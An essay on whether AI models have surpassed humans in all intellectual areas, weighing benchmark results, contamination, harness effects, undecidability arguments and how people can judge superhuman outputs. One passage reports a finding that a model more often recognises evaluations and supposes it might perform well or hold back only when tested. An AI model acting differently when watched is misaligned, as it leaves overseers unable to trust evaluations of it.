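By December 2026 machines did better than any person at some intellectual tasks and worse than competent people at others. According to the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown claimed when the company released its language model GPT-6.2 Astra that it surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains". But the claim that machines surpass humans in all areas is false if they trail the best people in even one.

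### Games without instructions

One way to test whether a machine can cope with something new is to give it a game it has never played, without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation built its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 from such games. The player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is, then reach it. People can solve all the games.

In September 2026 an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The harness is the software that connects the model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model keeps nothing between moves except the notes it chooses to write. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and it condenses long conversations so that it can continue them.

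| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected the score more than the model's reasoning effort did. OpenAI had complained about this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness. TNW later acknowledged, in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, that it had mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used a different harness, the Standard one.

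The higher score is the better guide to whether a machine can learn games. A woman who forgot everything after each move except what she had written down would probably play badly, but we wouldn't conclude that she was bad at learning games. The lower score is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all play under the same conditions.

ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than machines, even in games that both could solve. But with the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline is the median for those players who finished the level, out of about 500 members of the public, so the best players may have done much better. Astra therefore plays these games better than an ordinary person, which is less than Good or Bostrom had in mind.

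*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on the games with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI, because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. The games also have little room left to measure improvement.

### Problems that nobody had solved

A machine can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 such problems, all posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked them from the 652 that were still open in August 2026. He chose problems difficult and interesting enough that a human solution to any of them could appear in a leading journal. The machine must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check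 every step.

| Who tried | Budget | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra, official run | $300 and 72 hours per problem | 2 of 68 |
| Four other models, official run | The same | 0 of 68 |
| GPT-6 Astra, all of Epoch AI's attempts | Over $220,000 in total | 5 of 68 |
| Anyone, with or without AI, by 29 October 2026 | No limit | 17 of 68 |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which also reports that the training data of every model tested ended before anyone had solved any of the problems. Many of the 17 solutions came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI in October.

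The requirement to use Lean probably lowers the scores. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, its proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite. Results also vary between attempts. Astra disproved problem 74 in all six attempts, but proved problem 548 in only one of three.

Even two solutions are impressive. But the benchmark can't show whether people or machines are better at mathematics, because Bloom left out every problem that people had already solved. That selection gives people a score of zero, so a machine that solves even one problem looks better than they do.

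In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out that earlier demonstrations of AI mathematics were not systematic. OpenAI's October release has the same weakness on a larger scale. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and claimed solutions to at least 372, or about 9%. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), OpenAI did not disclose which problems the model failed to solve. If the failures were concentrated in geometry, for example, a geometer could still be better than the model in that field without knowing it.

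First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, does publish the failures. In October it gave five systems ten problems whose solutions were known to fit on 12 pages, and thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36, and ProofCouncil, a more elaborate system that uses Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Each problem was solved by at least one system, but no single system solved all ten, which is the difference between the weaker and stronger readings of "in all areas".

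### Exams, long tasks and laundry

Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in 2025, tests expert knowledge with 2,500 questions written by specialists in many subjects. No person could answer more than a fraction of them, so a machine could easily beat every individual on the exam as a whole without beating the experts in their own subjects. Suppose there were 100 subjects with equally many questions. A specialist who got 90% in her own subject and 5% in each of the others would average under 6%. A machine that got 50% in every subject would score far higher overall but still lose to each specialist in her own subject.

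Some of the official answers are also doubtful. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the exam's chemistry and biology questions and found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. If a tenth of an exam's official answers are wrong, a chemist who answers every question correctly will score about 90%, so a machine that scores 97% has probably had access to the official answers.

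The best-known measure of AI performance on long tasks is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Time horizons also aren't meant to show whether models are better than people, and failing half the time would be unacceptable in many jobs.

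Machines do much worse on some tests that imitate professional work. In November the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a set of tasks in 11 fields with a limit of eight hours each. According to *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a report on the Turkish technology site Tamindir, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of them, and every model scored zero in law. The scores were low partly because safety filters made models refuse some tasks. The companies that wrote the tasks also sell training data, so they benefit if developers think their models need more of it. Strict grading may also explain the zero in law. Measuring how far machines are behind lawyers would require lawyers to do the same tasks under the same time limit.

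The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were also worse than human researchers at deciding which ideas were worth pursuing. In a simulation that Laurente-Ticong describes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, nine models controlled a humanoid robot, and none got a single item of laundry into a washing machine. Laundry may not count as an intellectual domain, and a model's failures with a robot may be partly due to the robot. In a separate experiment, better control software raised GPT-6 Astra's success at standing bottles upright from 5 attempts in 10 to all 10, with no change to the model.

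Other abilities have no good measure. thezvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted, which he calls high intelligence and low wisdom. There is no accepted test of wisdom for comparing the model with humans.

### What is a high score worth?

Landgrebe and Smith think that benchmark scores are much weaker evidence of general intelligence than developers suppose. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects on which the best models scored about 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on this benchmark. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model couldn't solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some of the tests rejected programs that worked. Models from several companies could also reproduce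 some of the official solutions from memory, so the models had probably seen those solutions in training.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked out the problems that gave the model trouble. The 82 problems are about 16% of the full set of 500.

A test that rejects working programs makes models look worse than they are, while memorised solutions make them look better. The two faults are most misleading together. Suppose a test accepts a program only if one of its functions is called "parse_date", although the instructions never mention that name. A good programmer who has never seen the solution will probably fail, and a model that passes has probably seen it. A higher score near the top of such a benchmark may therefore mean that a model has memorised more solutions.

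In 2025, before the audit, researchers had already built a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, partly from commercial programs that aren't public. Leading models initially scored about 23% on it, compared with over 70% for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith accept that part of this gap comes from the harder tasks, so it doesn't show how much of the earlier scores came from memory. They also cite a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no method of detecting such contamination is consistently reliable.

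They trace these problems to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Chatbot Arena, for example, ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If ten versions are equally good, and chance typically shifts each score by about 10 points either way, the best score will on average be about 15 points too high, and the company will move up the ranking without having improved its model.

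Landgrebe and Smith say the audits weaken the evidence that machines have general intelligence, but they admit that the audits provide no evidence that machines can't have it.

### Were the answers absent from training?

Landgrebe and Smith still predict that better tests would show that machines cannot cope with anything absent from their training. But Astra found five proofs that nobody had found before, and such proofs are absent from training in a fairly demanding sense. The games in ARC-AGI-3 also count against the prediction, since players have to discover the rules as they play.

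To save the prediction, Landgrebe and Smith could appeal to their argument about non-ergodic processes, which concerns a world that keeps changing. Mathematics doesn't change in the relevant way. The rules of proof were the same in September 2026 as in the proofs Astra had learned from, so old problems were good practice for new ones. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar point about an earlier set of Astra's results. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, he applauded them but warned that mathematics, unlike cancer research and military strategy, gives right-or-wrong feedback and endless opportunities for practice.

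This reply is reasonable, but it narrows the prediction considerably. Machines can cope with things absent from their training when the rules are stable and they get feedback on whether they have succeeded. The prediction is now only that they will fail where conditions keep changing and nobody can readily tell a good answer from a bad one, which would also make their failure hard to show. The poor scores in law and finance don't clearly support this, because they come from a test in which somebody did decide which answers were good.

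### Is superintelligence undecidable?

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) that we may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived. They rely on Rice's theorem, treating "displays superintelligence" as one of the properties that no program can detect in every case.

The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a program S could determine whether any given program is superintelligent. Let A be a superintelligent program, and let p be any program. We can write a program q that first runs p, ignores the result, and then does whatever A would do. If p eventually stops, q gives the same answers as A, so it is superintelligent. Otherwise, q never answers anything, so it isn't. We could therefore use S's output for q to determine whether p stops. No program can determine this for every p, so S can't exist.

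The proof depends on A. If no program could be superintelligent, S would be easy to write, because it could always answer "no". So nobody can consistently use the theorem to show that superintelligence is undecidable and also hold that no program could have it.

The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from answering correctly about a particular machine. If one program ignores its input and prints "yes", and another does the same but prints "no", one of them is right about GPT-6 Astra. To know which, we need evidence about Astra, not a method that works for every conceivable program, including ones as odd as q. Fox compares this to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can sort all problems into those that belong to NP and those that don't, but computer scientists have proved that many particular problems belong.

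Fox also distinguishes what a machine computes from how it computes it, which includes how long it takes. Rice's theorem covers only what the machine computes. A program that took a thousand years over each answer could compute the same function as one that took a second. If being superintelligent includes answering in a reasonable time, the theorem doesn't apply directly. Whether a machine can answer a fixed list of questions within an hour each is decidable, because we can run it and time its answers.

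*Superintelligence cannot be contained* rejects considering only restricted kinds of program, because a superintelligent machine would use a general programming language and take the state of the world as its input. That is an obstacle for anyone who wants a guarantee about everything a machine will ever do, but people appoint professors without having such a guarantee about them.

### How many questions would be enough?

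In *Are people smarter than machines?*, Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2020) ask what we could learn from a machine's answers alone. They distinguish simulating human abilities, which means imitating them with limited success, from emulating them, which means matching or exceeding them. They prove that no finite number of questions can establish that a machine we cannot look inside computes even one simple function.

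Suppose a box can always tell whether a number is prime, and an examiner tests it on 1,000 numbers. A second box might give the same 1,000 answers but be wrong about one number that she didn't ask about. The examiner has the same evidence about both boxes, so she has to reach the same verdict on both, and she is wrong about one of them. Asking another 1,000 questions doesn't help, because a third box could be wrong about a number she still hasn't asked about.

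The proof also applies to people. No finite exam can establish with certainty that a child can add, which is Kripke's point about "plus" and "quus" again. The proof therefore shows that judges can't be certain, but it doesn't rule out knowledge. Maguire and colleagues accept that a well-designed test can make us very confident. If a machine correctly answers 1,000 questions drawn at random from a large pool, we can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than about 0.3% of the pool, because a machine that failed more often would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score.

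A greater difficulty is that no pool of questions covers "all areas". Somebody would have to list every intellectual domain and decide which questions belong to each, and the list would become incomplete as new domains appeared, as programming has since 1900.

A machine may also behave differently during a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) cites OpenAI's own finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it is being evaluated. The reasoning about 1,000 questions assumes that the machine treats the test questions like the rest of the pool. If it does its best only when it recognises a test, or holds back when it recognises one, even a perfect sample would mislead the judges.

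Maguire and colleagues recommend that human judges make up questions on the spot, cover many subjects, and build each question on the last answer. They also suggest paying expert teams to expose machines. Once a machine passes a test, they regard the test as broken and look for a harder one. This is a sensible way to find out what machines can't do. But if every success only discredits the test, no result can count in a machine's favour. To avoid this, the judges would have to agree beforehand on what they would accept.

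Maguire and colleagues also argue that machines can't surpass humanity as a whole. AlphaGo could beat any person at Go, but people then built AlphaGo Zero, which beat the original version by 100 games to 0. They infer that humanity must know something about Go that the software doesn't. But the builders mainly knew how to make a program learn. AlphaGo Zero found its own moves by playing against itself, and its builders would have lost to it too. The argument also depends on people, rather than machines, continuing to build the better programs.

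### Judging what nobody can follow

Judging a performance sometimes takes less skill than producing it. A beginner who knows the rules of chess can see that a grandmaster is in checkmate. Similarly, the proof checker Lean can check a proof that is too difficult for any person to find.

But someone still has to check that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, along with a version in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem, but by a different proof from the one in the paper. Mathematicians who wanted to learn how the machine had done it had been studying the wrong argument.

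Without Lean, it is harder to judge whether a proof is correct. Of the 372 problems that OpenAI claimed to have solved in October, only 127 came with code that a computer could check. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI soon withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts, none of which had a proof in Lean. Later that month, the company announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but didn't publish it. Five physicists are deciding what to do with the proof, and they first want to be convinced that it is correct. Until they have checked it, they can't know whether the machine has surpassed every mathematician on this problem or made a mistake.

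Maguire and colleagues claim that humanity as a whole "cannot make a mistake relative to a machine", because human consensus sets the standard for what counts as logically correct. But people can set a standard and still misjudge what meets it, and OpenAI's results make the claim hard to believe. In October its model produced what the company says is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a claim about how slow certain computations must be, which experts had long assumed to be true. If the disproof holds up, a machine has shown that the experts were wrong by their own standard of proof.

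### Where people set the standard

In some areas, the community's judgements seem to decide which answers are right, as well as setting the standard of proof. Whether a sentence sounds natural in English, for example, depends on what English speakers say and accept. Suppose each speaker agrees with the majority about 90% of the time, and a machine agrees with it 97% of the time. The machine is then a better judge of English than any individual speaker. But it can't be a better judge than the whole community, and it isn't clear what that would mean, because the community's judgements determine the right answer.

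Legal interpretation is similar up to a point. A machine might predict a supreme court's rulings better than any lawyer, but it couldn't interpret the law more authoritatively than the court, because the court's rulings are final. The American judge Robert Jackson remarked that his court was infallible only because it was final. Yet lawyers often criticise the reasoning in final rulings, for example because the judges overlooked a precedent. A machine could be better than the judges at avoiding such faults, and lawyers could recognise that it was.

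It is harder to say what would make a machine better at moral judgement. If whatever a community accepted were right, the first people to oppose slavery would have been mistaken until most others agreed with them, which is difficult to believe. So perhaps a machine could also be right when its whole community was wrong. People could recognise some improvements by their own standards. For instance, a machine might point out that somebody condemns cruelty to dogs but pays for the same treatment of pigs. But if the machine and its judges agree about all the facts, find no contradiction in each other's views and still disagree, the judges can't tell whether it is wiser than they are or has worse values. Even if the machine persuaded them, that wouldn't settle the matter, because Landgrebe and Smith's complaint that Chatbot Arena rewards answers for being persuasive would apply here too.

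Parts of taste can be tested, even though it seems the least promising area for a test. In an essay of 1757, David Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste a barrel of wine. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everybody laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom. The key shows that the two men had noticed something the others had missed. A chemical sensor might detect the key in seconds, but detecting it wouldn't show whether the wine was good.

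Go teachers once told their pupils not to invade a corner too early. AlphaGo's successors did it anyway and won, and professionals began to copy them. The players changed their taste because a game of Go has a winner, whatever anyone thinks of the style. If readers came to prefer poems by machines, the machines would be the better poets by those readers' standards. But someone who still preferred Emily Dickinson could reply that the readers' taste had got worse, and poetry has no final score to show that she was wrong.
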